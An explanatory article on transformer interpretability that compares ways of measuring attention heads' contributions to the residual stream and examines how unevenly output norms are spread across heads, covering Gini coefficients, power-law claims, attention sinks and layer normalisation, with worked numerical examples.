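# How attention output is spread across heads, and whether heads with small outputs can be causally critical

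## What does an attention head add to the residual stream, and how is its size measured?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost every large language model. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and in the usual setup it predicts the next token. For each token, the network holds a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) called the residual stream, which it updates through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention sublayer, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Each of these computes a new vector and adds it to the residual stream.

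An attention sublayer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel. BERT-base, an early language model from Google, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, has 32 in each of its 32 layers. Every head adds its own vector to the residual stream, and within one layer some of these vectors are much longer than others. Testing whether the model relies mainly on the long vectors and could manage without the short ones requires experiments on running models. It also requires a definition of "short", and the definitions in use can give very different results for the same head.

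### From attention weights to a vector

Take one head at one token position. The head scores the current token against every token it has access to and turns the scores into attention weights α_j, which are never negative and add up to one. It also multiplies each of those tokens' vectors by a learned matrix, the value matrix, to get a shorter value vector v_j. In a model with 768 numbers in its stream and 12 heads per layer, a value vector has 64. The head then takes the weighted sum:

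z_h = Σ_j α_j v_j

Here h labels the head and j runs over the tokens. The result z_h is the pre-projection head output. It is too short to add to the stream, so the layer has an output matrix, W_O, that converts it back to full width. Each head has its own block of that matrix, W_O^h, and multiplying by the block gives the head's contribution c_h. The layer's whole attention output, a, is the sum of the contributions:

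c_h = z_h W_O^h

a = Σ_h c_h

Most software doesn't compute each head's contribution separately. It concatenates the z_h vectors and multiplies the result once by the full output matrix. This gives the same output as adding up the separate contributions, because each z_h is multiplied only by its own block of the matrix, so the split into heads is exact. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai and colleagues, 2026) defines a head's contribution to the residual stream this way. The head norm is the Euclidean length of that vector, ‖c_h‖.

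Much early work on attention looked only at the weights α_j and treated heavily weighted tokens as important. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a large weight can multiply a tiny vector. They wrote a head's output as Σ_j α_j f(x_j), where f(x_j) is a token's vector after the value matrix and the output block. They then measured the length ‖α_j f(x_j)‖ instead of the weight alone.

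BERT inserts a separator token at the end of each passage, and many heads give it very large attention weights, although earlier work had found that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. On 992 Wikipedia excerpts, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the weight on the separator and the length of its transformed vector, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The large weights on the separator were multiplying very short vectors, so the products were small.

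They measured the length of each token's term within a head, though, and these lengths don't add up to the head norm because the terms can point in different directions. They also averaged the lengths for each head in a German-to-English translation system. Heads with larger averages gave better word alignments when the target was the word the decoder had just taken in (the rank correlation with alignment error was −0.44), but worse ones when the target was the word the decoder was about to produce (+0.56). These figures come from a single training run, but they are an early sign that a head with a large norm isn't necessarily good at everything.

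Bias terms slightly complicate measuring a head's output. Some models add a fixed vector after the output matrix, which belongs to no head. Some also add a fixed vector to every value vector. Because the attention weights sum to one, this makes the head add the same constant to the residual stream whatever the text. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) included this constant in f, while *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) moved it into a separate bias term. The choice hardly matters when comparing tokens, but it could matter when comparing heads, because a head with a large constant has a large norm even when it passes on no information about the input.

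### Before or after the output matrix

In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for heads with negligible output in 14 models. They measured ‖z_h‖, the length of a head's output before the output matrix, instead of the length of c_h. In their appendix, they explain that they wanted to keep the output matrix's parameters out of the measurement because the matrix mixes all the heads into one shared space, where two contributions may cancel. They add that this choice doesn't affect the intervention, since setting z_h to zero also sets c_h to zero.

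The second point is clearly right, but the first is less convincing. Whether contributions cancel doesn't depend on which vector a researcher measures, and measuring z_h only hides the cancellation. The pre-projection norm ‖z_h‖ can also change when the model's predictions don't. If a head has its own value matrix, doubling every number in that matrix and halving every number in the head's output block offset each other exactly, so every prediction and the head norm ‖c_h‖ stay the same, but ‖z_h‖ doubles. An advantage of z_h is that the model already computes it, whereas c_h takes an extra multiplication for every head.

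Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reran their test on three models with c_h instead of z_h, counting how many heads they could zero out while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, within 1% of the original. They could remove an average of 8.60% of heads using z_h and 8.29% using c_h. Using z_h, they could remove more heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (10.97% against 9.88%) but fewer in Qwen2.5-7B (7.54% against 9.04%). These results suggest that the choice of measure has little effect on the total number of removable heads. They are weaker evidence about individual heads, because two measures can flag the same number of heads without flagging the same ones.

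### When heads cancel

Heads' outputs can cancel when they are added together, so the size of a head's output can be a poor guide to its share of the layer's total. For example, suppose the stream had only two numbers per token and a layer had three heads, which add (3, 1), (−3, 0) and (0, 1). The 3 and −3 cancel, so the sum is (0, 2).

| Head | Contribution | Norm | Share of total norm | Signed share | Proximity share | Sum without this head |
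|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 44% | 50% | 0% | (−3, 1) |
| Second | (−3, 0) | 3.00 | 42% | 0% | 0% | (3, 2) |
| Third | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 14% | 50% | 100% | (0, 1) |

By norm, the third head looks minor. But most of what the first two heads add is a long horizontal push in opposite directions, which disappears from the total. The signed share picks this up. It takes the part of each contribution that lies along the layer's output and divides by the squared length of that output:

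signed share = ⟨c_h, a⟩ / ‖a‖²

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. The third head's share is 2 divided by 4, or 50%. The smallest head supplies half of the result, and the second largest supplies none.

The second head still matters to the layer's output, because removing it would move that output from (0, 2) to (3, 2), a much larger change than removing the third head would cause. A head's norm is exactly the distance the layer's output moves when that head's contribution is set to zero. The signed share instead describes how much each head contributes to the sum when every head is in place. A head whose output opposes the total has a negative share, so the other heads' shares add up to more than 100%. If the heads nearly cancel, ‖a‖² is close to zero and the shares become very large.

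The last measure in the table comes from Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, who call their method ALTI and who had two complaints about plain norms. One is that a norm throws away direction. The other is that a few coordinates in these models take on disproportionately large values, and a Euclidean norm squares every coordinate, so those few can dominate. Their alternative scores a vector by how close it lies to the output, using the sum of absolute differences. With ‖·‖₁ for a sum of absolute values, and heads substituted for the tokens they applied it to, the score is

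max(0, ‖a‖₁ − ‖a − c_h‖₁)

divided by the total of the same quantity over all the heads. In the example ‖a‖₁ is 2. The three contributions lie at distances 4, 5 and 1 from the sum, so the first two score zero and the third head takes all the credit.

That result seems too harsh on the first head, which supplies half of the vertical movement. The harshness comes from how the score is calculated. If a contribution is smaller than the total in every coordinate, the score adds the sizes of the coordinates whose signs match the total's and subtracts the sizes of the others. If a coordinate overshoots the total, the excess counts against the head. Because negative scores are set to zero, a head that opposes the output gets the same score as a head that adds nothing, whereas the signed share would distinguish them. In ALTI as published, the output vector includes the residual connection and the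 normalisation step that follows, as well as the heads' sum.

*Information Flow Routes* (2024), by Ferrando and Voita, does score individual heads directly. It draws a graph of which vectors feed into which, assigns an importance to each head's links, discards the links below a threshold and rescales the rest. MLPs generally scored as more important than heads. A component's measured share depends on how finely the model is divided, and the paper treats this result as expected because each head is a small part of its attention block, while the MLP is scored whole.

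The same paper notes that its method, information flow routes, finds everything that contributed to a prediction. Patching, which swaps in activations from a contrasting prompt, finds only what is needed for the task but not for the contrasting prompt. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both methods to study multilingual models, reports that information flow routes tend to find more generic components and larger circuits. A measure of contribution would be expected to find generic components, because a head can add a lot to the residual stream on every input without doing anything specific to the task.

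### Why raw norms don't compare across layers

Comparing heads across layers, rather than within one layer, is also complicated by changes in the norm of the residual stream. In 2023 measurements of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, the stream's norm grew by about 4.5% per layer over most of the network. That compounds to nearly a factor of five between layers 5 and 41, so a head whose output has a norm of 10 at layer 5 would need a norm of about 49 at layer 41 to make up the same fraction of the stream.

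Attention outputs in GPT-2 XL grew at a similar rate to the residual stream until roughly layer 30 and then fell behind. A late head's output can therefore have a larger norm than any early head's and still be a smaller part of the stream. In the same measurements, however, the stream shrank with depth in some models from the research group EleutherAI.

Accumulation is part of the explanation. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) note in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that at the start of training every sublayer adds a vector of the same expected length, so the running total grows and each later addition is a smaller fraction of it. Training could offset this by making the later weights larger, but most training runs use weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

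A step called layer normalisation makes the fraction matter more than the length. In current designs each sublayer normalises the stream before using it: it subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. (Many recent models use a variant that leaves out the subtraction.) Ferrando and colleagues write the operation as

LN(u) = L u / σ(u) + β

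where L is a fixed linear map, σ(u) is the standard deviation and β is the offset. Because L is linear, the split into heads survives, and a head's contribution reaches the next sublayer as L c_h / σ(u). But σ(u) depends on everything in the stream. If every vector in it doubled in length, σ would double too and the next sublayer would receive the same input as before. If only the rest of the stream doubled, the head's part would shrink to roughly half, although the head itself had done nothing different.

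BERT normalises after each addition, which keeps the norm of its residual stream from building up across layers. Kobayashi and colleagues found an average vector norm of 21.6 going into layer 7 and 20.5 going into layer 12. Comparing norms across layers is therefore safer in BERT than in GPT-2 XL, and findings from one design may not apply to the other.

One remedy is to divide the length of each contribution by the length of the stream. Csordás and colleagues did this for whole sublayers of Llama 3.1 70B, on ten grade-school math problems. The relative size of the contributions held fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Their direction changed at about the same depth as the drop. Through much of the first half, the sublayers' outputs pointed partly against the stream, which the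 researchers interpret as erasing features. From the middle on, the outputs pointed along the stream and strengthened what was already there.

These figures are for the attention output as a whole, so they don't show how large the individual heads' outputs are. In the example above, three heads with a combined norm of 7.2 produced an output of length 2. A drop in the layer's output could mean that the heads write less or that they cancel more. A small relative contribution can also still matter, since the same study found that skipping a late layer changed the model's current prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one.

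Sandoval-Segura and colleagues instead divide by the layer's average. In Llama 3.2 3B, they note, a value vector of length 1.0 may be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last. Their layer-relative score divides a head's average norm (of z_h, in their case) by the mean over all heads in its layer, so a score below 0.1 means less than a tenth of the layer's average. This puts heads from different depths on one scale, but it discards information about how much the layer as a whole adds. One head with a very large norm can also distort the scores. If nine heads have norm 1 and a tenth has norm 11, the mean is 2, and the nine heads each score 0.5.

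### Averaging over tokens

A head produces a different vector at every token position, so summarizing its size in one number also requires a rule for combining positions. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues mostly average the norms over the sequence, but they also try the norm at the last token alone, because multiple-choice benchmarks take the answer from that position. They set each threshold to flag about 10% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Both rules flagged 58% of the heads that either one flagged. Li and colleagues instead take a root mean square of c_h over positions in the second half of each sequence, which gives extra weight to positions where a head's output is large.

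The rules can give very different results. Suppose one head adds a vector of length 1 at each of 100 positions, and another adds a vector of length 100 at one position and nothing at the other 99. Their average norms are the same, but the second head's root mean square norm is ten times larger. Under the last-token rule, the second head's size is probably zero.

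## How unevenly is output size spread over the heads of a layer?

Once researchers have chosen a measure and an averaging rule, they get one number per head in each layer. The smallest GPT-2 model has 12 heads per layer, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B has 40. An obvious guess is that a fifth of the heads hold about four fifths of the total, as in the Pareto rule. Nobody appears to have published the figures that would settle this for head norms, but several studies narrow the possibilities.

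### Summarizing a layer in one number

The simplest summary is the top-k share, which is the sum of the k largest norms in the layer divided by the sum of all the norms. It is easy to interpret, but it depends on the choice of k, and two layers with the same top-two share can have quite different distributions of norms across their remaining heads.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, takes in the whole list. Pick two heads at random, find the average gap between their norms, and divide it by twice the mean norm. With N heads sorted from smallest to largest, so that n_1 is the smallest norm, this works out as

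G = 2 Σ_i i·n_i / (N Σ_i n_i) − (N + 1)/N

*MAGIC* (2026), a paper on hallucination in medical image-and-text models, applies this formula to attention weights. The result ranges from 0, when all N heads are equal, to (N − 1)/N, when one head accounts for the entire total. The maximum is therefore about 0.92 in a 12-head layer and 0.97 in a 32-head layer.

The effective number of heads is

N_eff = (Σ_h n_h)² / Σ_h n_h²

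If five heads have equal norms and the rest have zero, the result is 5. In general it equals N/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean, so it falls as the norms become more uneven. Physicists call a ratio of this form a participation ratio. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) uses one to count directions instead of heads, and divides it by the total number of directions so that results can be compared when that total differs.

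A hypothetical layer has ten heads, two with norm 4 and eight with norm 0.25. The norms add up to 10, and the two large heads account for 80% of that. For the Gini coefficient, the sum Σ i·n_i is 0.25 × 36 for the eight small heads plus 4 × 19 for the two large ones, or 85. This gives G = 170/100 − 1.1 = 0.6. The squared norms add up to 32.5, so the effective number of heads is 100/32.5, or about 3.1. The table also gives results for squared norms and for a second layer with one head of norm 7 and nine of norm 1/3.

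| Layer | Quantity | Largest head | Top two heads | Gini | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads of 4, eight of 0.25 | Norm | 40% | 80% | 0.60 | 3.1 |
| Two heads of 4, eight of 0.25 | Squared norm | 49% | 98.5% | 0.78 | 2.1 |
| One head of 7, nine of 1/3 | Norm | 70% | 73% | 0.60 | 2.0 |

Both layers have a Gini coefficient of 0.6, although two heads share the lead in the first layer and one head dominates the second, so a Gini value is hard to interpret on its own. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) offers a rule of thumb: above 0.6 one value is much greater than the others, around 0.5 several values share the lead, and below 0.3 there is no real concentration. The rule is based on the effects of patching about ten subspaces of a model's activations. The first layer in the table is at the 0.6 threshold but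 has two equally large heads, so applying the rule to heads also requires looking at the norms.

### What is being added up

Squaring the norms in the first layer raised the top two heads' share from 80% to 98.5%. Both figures are correct, but which one better describes the layer's output depends on the directions of the heads' contributions.

For the same ten norms, each head's share of the output depends on the directions of the contributions. If all ten point the same way, their lengths add, so each head's signed share equals its share of the norm, and the two large heads supply 80% of the output. If all ten are perpendicular to one another, every cross term is zero, so the dot product of a head's contribution with the total is the head's own squared norm. Its signed share then equals its share of the squared norm, and the two large heads supply 98.5%. If the two large contributions cancel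 and the eight small ones point the same way, each small head supplies an eighth.

Real layers fall somewhere between these. *HydraHead* (2026) compared the outputs of all 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers of 16 heads. Within a layer, the similarity between pairs of heads varied widely, and most layers had at least one pair with nearly perpendicular outputs. If the same is true of the vectors that heads add to the residual stream, no single conversion from the norm of a head's output to its share of the layer's output will work across a whole layer.

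The choice of quantity can affect measured concentration more than the choice of statistic. In one example, *Decomposing Representation Space* reports a Gini coefficient of 0.46 for the raw patching effects. Dividing each effect by the dimension of its subspace lowers the coefficient to 0.22, and dividing by the variance instead raises it to 0.52. By the paper's rule of thumb, the experiment shows either moderate concentration or none, depending on the quantity used.

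Papers use the word "contribution" for several quantities, so a statement that a few heads make most of the contribution could refer to any of them. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) defines a head's "contribution value" as the average length of its pre-projection output. Other papers use "contribution" for the vector after the output matrix, for a proximity score, or for a measure of importance to the final answer.

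Averaging each head's norm over tokens before computing its share of the total tends to hide concentration. Suppose that at each token one of ten heads writes a vector of norm 10 and the others write nothing, and that each head is active on a tenth of the tokens. The Gini coefficient at every token is 0.9, the maximum for ten heads. But each head's average norm is 1, so the Gini coefficient of the averages is 0. More generally, the sum of the k largest average norms can never exceed the average, over tokens, of the sum of the k largest norms at each token.

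### Evidence from running models

*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) takes the closest look at head norms within a layer. It studies GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each, and measures norms after the output matrix, so these are head norms proper. The inputs were 100 short factual prompts that the model completed correctly, such as one asking for the capital of Norway.

They wanted to know which heads determine the content of the attention output. They read that content with the logit lens, which passes an intermediate vector through the model's final normalization and output layer to rank the whole vocabulary. They ranked the heads in each layer by norm, took the top 50 tokens for each head and for the layer's attention output, and counted how many appeared in both lists. Only the few heads with the largest norms shared many tokens with the layer's output.

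For comparison, two random sets of 50 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary would share 0.05 tokens on average. Katz and Belinkov saw the same pattern in GPT-2 XL, and again when they included prompts that the model got wrong. Including those prompts matters because GPT-2 medium answers only about 8% of the prompts in that dataset correctly. In one of their examples, a prompt about the country whose capital is Buenos Aires, the head with the largest norm in the eighth block of GPT-2 small had "Argentina" as its top token. The probability of "Argentina" rose from under 1% at the block's input to about 63% at its output.

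These results show that size and content are related, but they don't measure each head's share of the layer's output. The final normalization in the logit lens removes most information about a vector's length, so the overlap score compares directions, and norm is used only to rank the heads. Longer vectors also align better with a sum that includes them, for purely geometric reasons. If the ten contributions in the example layer were perpendicular to each other, each large head would have a cosine similarity of 0.70 with the total, and each small head 0.04.

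Even a mild inequality in norm produces a gap in similarity. With three heads of norm 2 and seven of norm 1, again perpendicular, the similarities are 0.46 and 0.23, although the top three heads account for only 46% of the total norm. A cutoff at the top 50 of some 50,000 tokens could exaggerate this gap. Katz and Belinkov's finding is therefore compatible with both an 80/20 split and a much flatter one.

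They also observed that the heads' norms vary from one generated text to another. If different heads are largest on different prompts, a layer could be quite unequal on each prompt but look more even when averaged over prompts.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (*SinkRouter*, 2026) also measured contributions after the output matrix, and divided them by the norm of the residual stream entering the attention sublayer. They compared heads that give more than 70% of their attention to the first token with heads that give it less than 30%. In most layers, the first group wrote much shorter vectors, which were also less aligned with the layer's total. The lower alignment makes these heads' signed shares even smaller than their norms suggest, though some of the difference in alignment is the same geometric effect as in the ten-head example. The next section discusses why attention to the first token goes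 with short vectors.

This shows that a layer can contain two groups of heads with clearly different norms. To calculate the share of heads with negligible norms, we would also need the size of each group and the norms of the heads between the two cutoffs. SinkRouter, the system the paper describes, skips about 60% of heads while generating text, but Liu and colleagues chose that figure as a budget and tuned the system to meet it, so it doesn't measure how many heads have negligible norms.

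Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) make the most explicit statement about concentration, though for a different kind of model. They studied a version of DeBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, that classifies prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, meaning text written to hijack a language model's instructions. On 30,000 prompts, two thirds of them harmless, they report that a few heads dominate each layer's contributions while most contribute little, and that this imbalance grows in deeper layers. In the first layer, the same head contributed most for both harmless prompts and attacks. In the last layer, one head contributed most when the model correctly classified a harmless prompt, and a different head did when it correctly classified an attack.

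The paper applies the ALTI proximity score to heads and gives no numerical share. This score can make a layer look much more concentrated than its norms do. In the three-head example from the previous section, the Gini coefficient is 0.20 for the norms but 0.67, the highest possible value for three heads, for the proximity shares. The scores therefore can't show whether contributions in the last layer of this classifier have very unequal norms, or have fairly similar norms and differ in how well they line up with the output. They do show again that the leading head can depend on the input, which an average over all 30,000 prompts would partly hide.

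### Is there an 80/20 split?

A literature search in October 2026, including searches for "80/20", found no published figure for the share of head norm held by the top k heads in any model. The 80/20 idea has probably drawn support from findings about other quantities.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation to trace a translation model's predictions back to its heads, and found that only a small subset of heads seemed to be important for translation. A head's relevance to a prediction is a separate measurement from the length of its output, and whether the two agree is an empirical question. The paper's subtitle describes the specialized heads as doing "the heavy lifting", which is easy to misread as a claim about output size.

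The closest claim to a Pareto pattern in head size is about weights rather than outputs. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small subset of heads in trained transformers develops weights with much larger norms than average. The study covered two sizes of RoBERTa, OPT-6.7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers computed the norm of every row in each query, key and value matrix, and of every column in each output matrix. For each matrix, they set a threshold two standard deviations above the mean norm, then scored each head by adding up the amounts by which its rows and columns exceeded the threshold.

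The paper does not give the number of outlier heads or their share of the total. Outlier rows are a minority by definition, because at most a fifth of the numbers in any list can lie two or more standard deviations above the mean. These outliers could be concentrated in a few heads or spread over many.

Weights also say less about output than one might expect. Because a pre-projection output is a weighted average of value vectors, a head's norm has a ceiling:

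‖c_h‖ ≤ ‖W_V^h‖ · ‖W_O^h‖ · max_j ‖x_j‖

Here x_j is the normalized vector for token j, W_V^h is the head's value matrix, and the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026), a paper about training methods, uses this kind of relation to argue that heads with larger value and output weights tend to contribute more to the layer's output. It also reports that weight norms vary substantially between heads in trained models. But the weights only set an upper limit on output size, so a head with large weights can still write a short vector if it attends to tokens with tiny value vectors. Dewage and colleagues also include query and key weights in their score, and these affect output size only by changing where the head attends.

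### Why a layer is too small to show a power law

A power law is a much stronger claim than an 80/20 split, though such a split is sometimes taken as a sign of one. In a Pareto distribution, the fraction of heads with a norm above x is (x_min/x)^α, where x_min is the smallest norm and α sets how quickly the tail thins out. If α is above 1, the fraction p of heads with the largest norms holds p^(1 − 1/α) of the total norm, so the top fifth holds 80% when α is about 1.16.

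With that α, a layer of 32 heads would have about 14 heads with norms above twice the minimum, 6 above four times, 3 above eight times and 1 above sixteen times. Only a handful of heads would therefore fall in the range that distinguishes a power law from other distributions. The usual estimate of α has a standard error of about α/√N, which is 0.2 for 32 heads, so two standard errors either way gives a range from 0.75 to 1.57. At the upper end, the top fifth of heads would hold 56% of the norm. At the lower end, the distribution has no finite mean, so the formula doesn't give a share. With 12 heads, the share at the upper end would be 48%. These figures assume that the power law is correct and that the heads are independent samples from it, but heads trained together are not independent.

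Distributions other than a power law can also produce an 80/20 split. For example, if the logarithms of the heads' output norms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.68, the top fifth of heads holds 80% of the total.

Pooling the heads of every layer would give a larger sample, but it can produce a power law that doesn't exist within any layer. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports that the stream's norm grows by a roughly constant factor per layer in many language models. Suppose attention outputs also grew by a constant factor per layer, and all heads within a layer had the same norm. The pooled density of norms would then fall in proportion to 1/x, where x is the norm. This would appear as a power law's straight line on a log-log plot, even though the heads within each layer were equal.

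Dividing each norm by its layer's mean removes this effect. But the pooled list would still mix layers whose norms have differently shaped distributions, so its tail might not resemble the tail of any one layer.

### A limit from published thresholds

Existing data limit the top share for one open model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. In the study of removable heads described earlier, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues looked for the layer-relative cutoff that selects the smallest 15% of its heads. On MMLU, that cutoff was an average pre-projection norm of 0.457 times the layer's mean, so the other 85% of heads were at or above it. The arithmetic below uses their cutoff, but they don't derive a top-k share themselves.

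Set the layer's mean norm to 1, so that the total is 1 per head. The bottom 80% of heads includes the 15% below the cutoff, which might contribute nothing. The other 65% each have at least 0.457. Together the bottom 80% hold at least

0.65 × 0.457 ≈ 0.30

of the total, which leaves at most about 70% for the top fifth. The study also reports cutoffs for two other benchmarks. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, the cutoff was 0.435 and the limit is 72%. On WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to, the cutoff was 0.473 and the limit is 69%. So by this measure the model falls short of 80/20 on all three.

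The same cutoff also sets a minimum for the top fifth's share. The smallest 15% of heads on MMLU hold at most 0.15 × 0.457, or about 7%, of the total. The other 85% must hold at least 93%, so the top fifth holds between 22% and 70%. It would hold 20% if all heads were equal, 36% if norms were spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and 52% if they followed an exponential distribution. The true figure for OLMo-2 could be close to any of these.

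The limit applies to the average over layers, inputs and token positions. Some layers have more small heads than others, and one of them could exceed 70%. Concentration at individual tokens could also be higher than the average. The limit barely constrains the size of a single dominant head. In a layer with 32 heads, the largest could hold up to 63% of the norm and still be consistent with all the numbers above.

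It doesn't limit squared norms either. A layer at the extreme, where 15% of heads have norm zero, 65% have norm 0.457 and the top fifth have norms of about 3.5, would have 70% of its norm in the top fifth but 95% of its squared norm. It also doesn't carry over to norms after the output matrix, because each head's block of that matrix can stretch vectors by a different amount. The top fifth of heads in this model could therefore still hold 80% of the norm measured after the output matrix.

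### Differences between models and layers

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared the whole distribution of scores between models, and plotted it in their appendix for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move one model's scores to match the other's. The Llama and OLMo-2 models were more similar to each other on layer-relative norm than to the Qwen2.5 models.

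Within the Qwen2.5 family, the four sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters had similar distributions. The 14-billion-parameter model differed from them on nearly every score, including those based on head output. The researchers suggest that larger models may specialize their heads differently. Supervised fine-tuning and fine-tuning on preferences both left the distributions almost unchanged.

Layer-relative norms always average 1, so any Wasserstein distance between two models reflects a difference in the shape of their distributions. It also follows from the definitions that the models' Gini coefficients, calculated over all heads together, can't differ by more than this distance. The near-zero distances between base and fine-tuned models therefore imply nearly equal concentration. But a large distance, like the one for Qwen2.5-14B, doesn't show which model is more concentrated, or whether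 they differ in concentration at all.

Dewage and colleagues suggest that weight norms may vary less between heads in smaller models. They base this on finding that a gradient-based method of choosing heads to remove did better than theirs in RoBERTa-base but not in RoBERTa-large. This evidence is indirect, and the gradient-based method also did better in the much larger Llama 3 8B.

Evidence on depth is patchy. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, heads with small pre-projection norms appeared throughout the network, and the percentage in each layer was similar across the three benchmarks. Other studies report that the earliest layers are unusual. Liu and colleagues found that the first two layers differed from the rest, especially in how heads lined up with the total. In GPT-2 medium, Katz and Belinkov found little shared vocabulary between vectors inside the attention sublayer in the first four to six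 layers. Only Bouger and colleagues describe concentration as increasing with depth, and they measured proximity scores in a classifier. It is still unknown whether head norms also become more unequal with depth in a model that generates text, though this could be checked on any open model with a few lines of code.

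## Why do some heads write large vectors and others small ones?

The norm of a head's contribution is the product of three numbers:

‖c_h‖ = (Σ_j α_j ‖v_j‖) · r · g

The sum in brackets is the average length of the head's value vectors, weighted by attention. The factor r = ‖z_h‖ / Σ_j α_j ‖v_j‖ is the fraction of that length left after the head adds the weighted vectors together, and it lies between 0 and 1. The gain g = ‖z_h W_O^h‖ / ‖z_h‖ is the factor by which the head's output block stretches or shrinks z_h. A head's contribution can be short because any of these three quantities is small.

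The gain depends on the vector's direction, because an output block can stretch some vectors and shrink others. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* that the value matrix and the output block amount to a single matrix applied to each token's vector, since the averaging between them is linear. That is why doubling one and halving the other left the head norm unchanged in the earlier example.

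A token's value vector is short when the value matrix shrinks vectors pointing in the direction of that token's residual stream. The length of the residual stream has little effect, because normalisation evens out the lengths of residual streams before the heads use them.

### What averaging does to length

Suppose a head attends equally to n tokens whose value vectors all have length ℓ and point in unrelated directions. The squared length of a sum is the sum of the squared lengths plus the dot products between different vectors. For unrelated directions those dot products are close to zero on average, which leaves

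‖z_h‖² ≈ n · (ℓ/n)² = ℓ²/n

so ‖z_h‖ is about ℓ/√n. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 such tokens ends up with a vector a tenth as long as the ones it averaged. A head that attends to a single token keeps the full length. With uneven weights the result is about ℓ√(Σ_j α_j²), so the largest weights matter most.

Real value vectors may share a component, which averaging would preserve while shrinking the rest. Suppose the vectors have length 1 and share a component of length 0.3. Averaging 100 of them gives a vector of length 0.315 instead of 0.1, and averaging 10,000 of them still gives 0.3.

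### Attention sinks

Softmax, the function that produces attention weights, makes them add up to one, so a head must always attend to something. In many models, heads put much of their attention on a token with little relevant content, usually the first. This token is called an attention sink. In a 15-billion-parameter model that Qiu and colleagues trained, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

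Attention to the sink adds little to a head's output if the sink's value vector is short. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* that the sink's value vector in Llama 3.1 8B was much shorter than other tokens' value vectors. They measured the vectors after multiplying them by the output matrix, so that matrix doesn't undo the difference in length. Liu and colleagues report first-token value norms close to zero across layers, measured before the output matrix. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set the first token's value vector to exactly zero, and performance barely changed.

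Sink values aren't close to zero in every model, though. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 sink tokens with 10,000 ordinary ones in diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over many steps. The average value norm was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for ordinary tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. A head in LLaDA that puts 95% of its attention on a sink could therefore write a longer vector than a head that averages 100 unrelated tokens. The first vector would have a norm of about 2.24, which is 95% of 2.36, and the second about 0.76, because averaging 100 unrelated vectors shrinks the norm to about a tenth.

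The triangle inequality limits how long any head's pre-projection output can be:

‖z_h‖ ≤ Σ_j α_j ‖v_j‖

Suppose ordinary value vectors have length 1, the sink's has length 0.1, and a head puts 95% of its attention on the sink. The head's output then has length at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145. It reaches that limit only if all the value vectors point the same way, so it is usually shorter. The table compares this head with others, assuming the sink's value vector is perpendicular to the rest.

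| Where the head attends | Length of z_h |
|---|---|
| One ordinary token | 1.000 |
| 100 unrelated tokens, evenly | 0.100 |
| 100 tokens that share a component of length 0.3, evenly | 0.315 |
| 95% on the sink, 5% on one ordinary token | 0.107 |
| 95% on the sink, 5% spread evenly over 25 unrelated tokens | 0.096 |

A head that averages information from 100 tokens can therefore have nearly the same output norm as a mostly idle head that attends mainly to a sink token.

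In long texts the two effects combine. Liu and colleagues measured attention weights in Llama 3.1 8B on 500 long-context samples. At 16,000 tokens, when a head gave about 80% of its attention to the first token, the largest weight on any other token averaged about 2%. If the value vectors were unrelated and equally long, the length of their weighted sum would be about one value vector's length times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. That sum can't exceed the largest weight times the total weight, so the remaining 20% of attention would contribute at most about 6% of a value vector's length. When the first token received about 40%, the same calculation gives at most 12% for the other 59%. Much of the loss of length in these heads could therefore come from spreading attention thinly, with the sink accounting for the rest.

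The clearest direct evidence on head norms comes from the same study, which found, as described in the previous section, that heads attending mostly to the first token write much shorter vectors in most layers. The researchers sorted heads separately at each generation step, so a head could switch between the high-attention and low-attention groups. Their plots show a substantial gap, but they give no average ratio to compare with the bound. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the sink, because heads that often attend to the first token might also have weaker output blocks.

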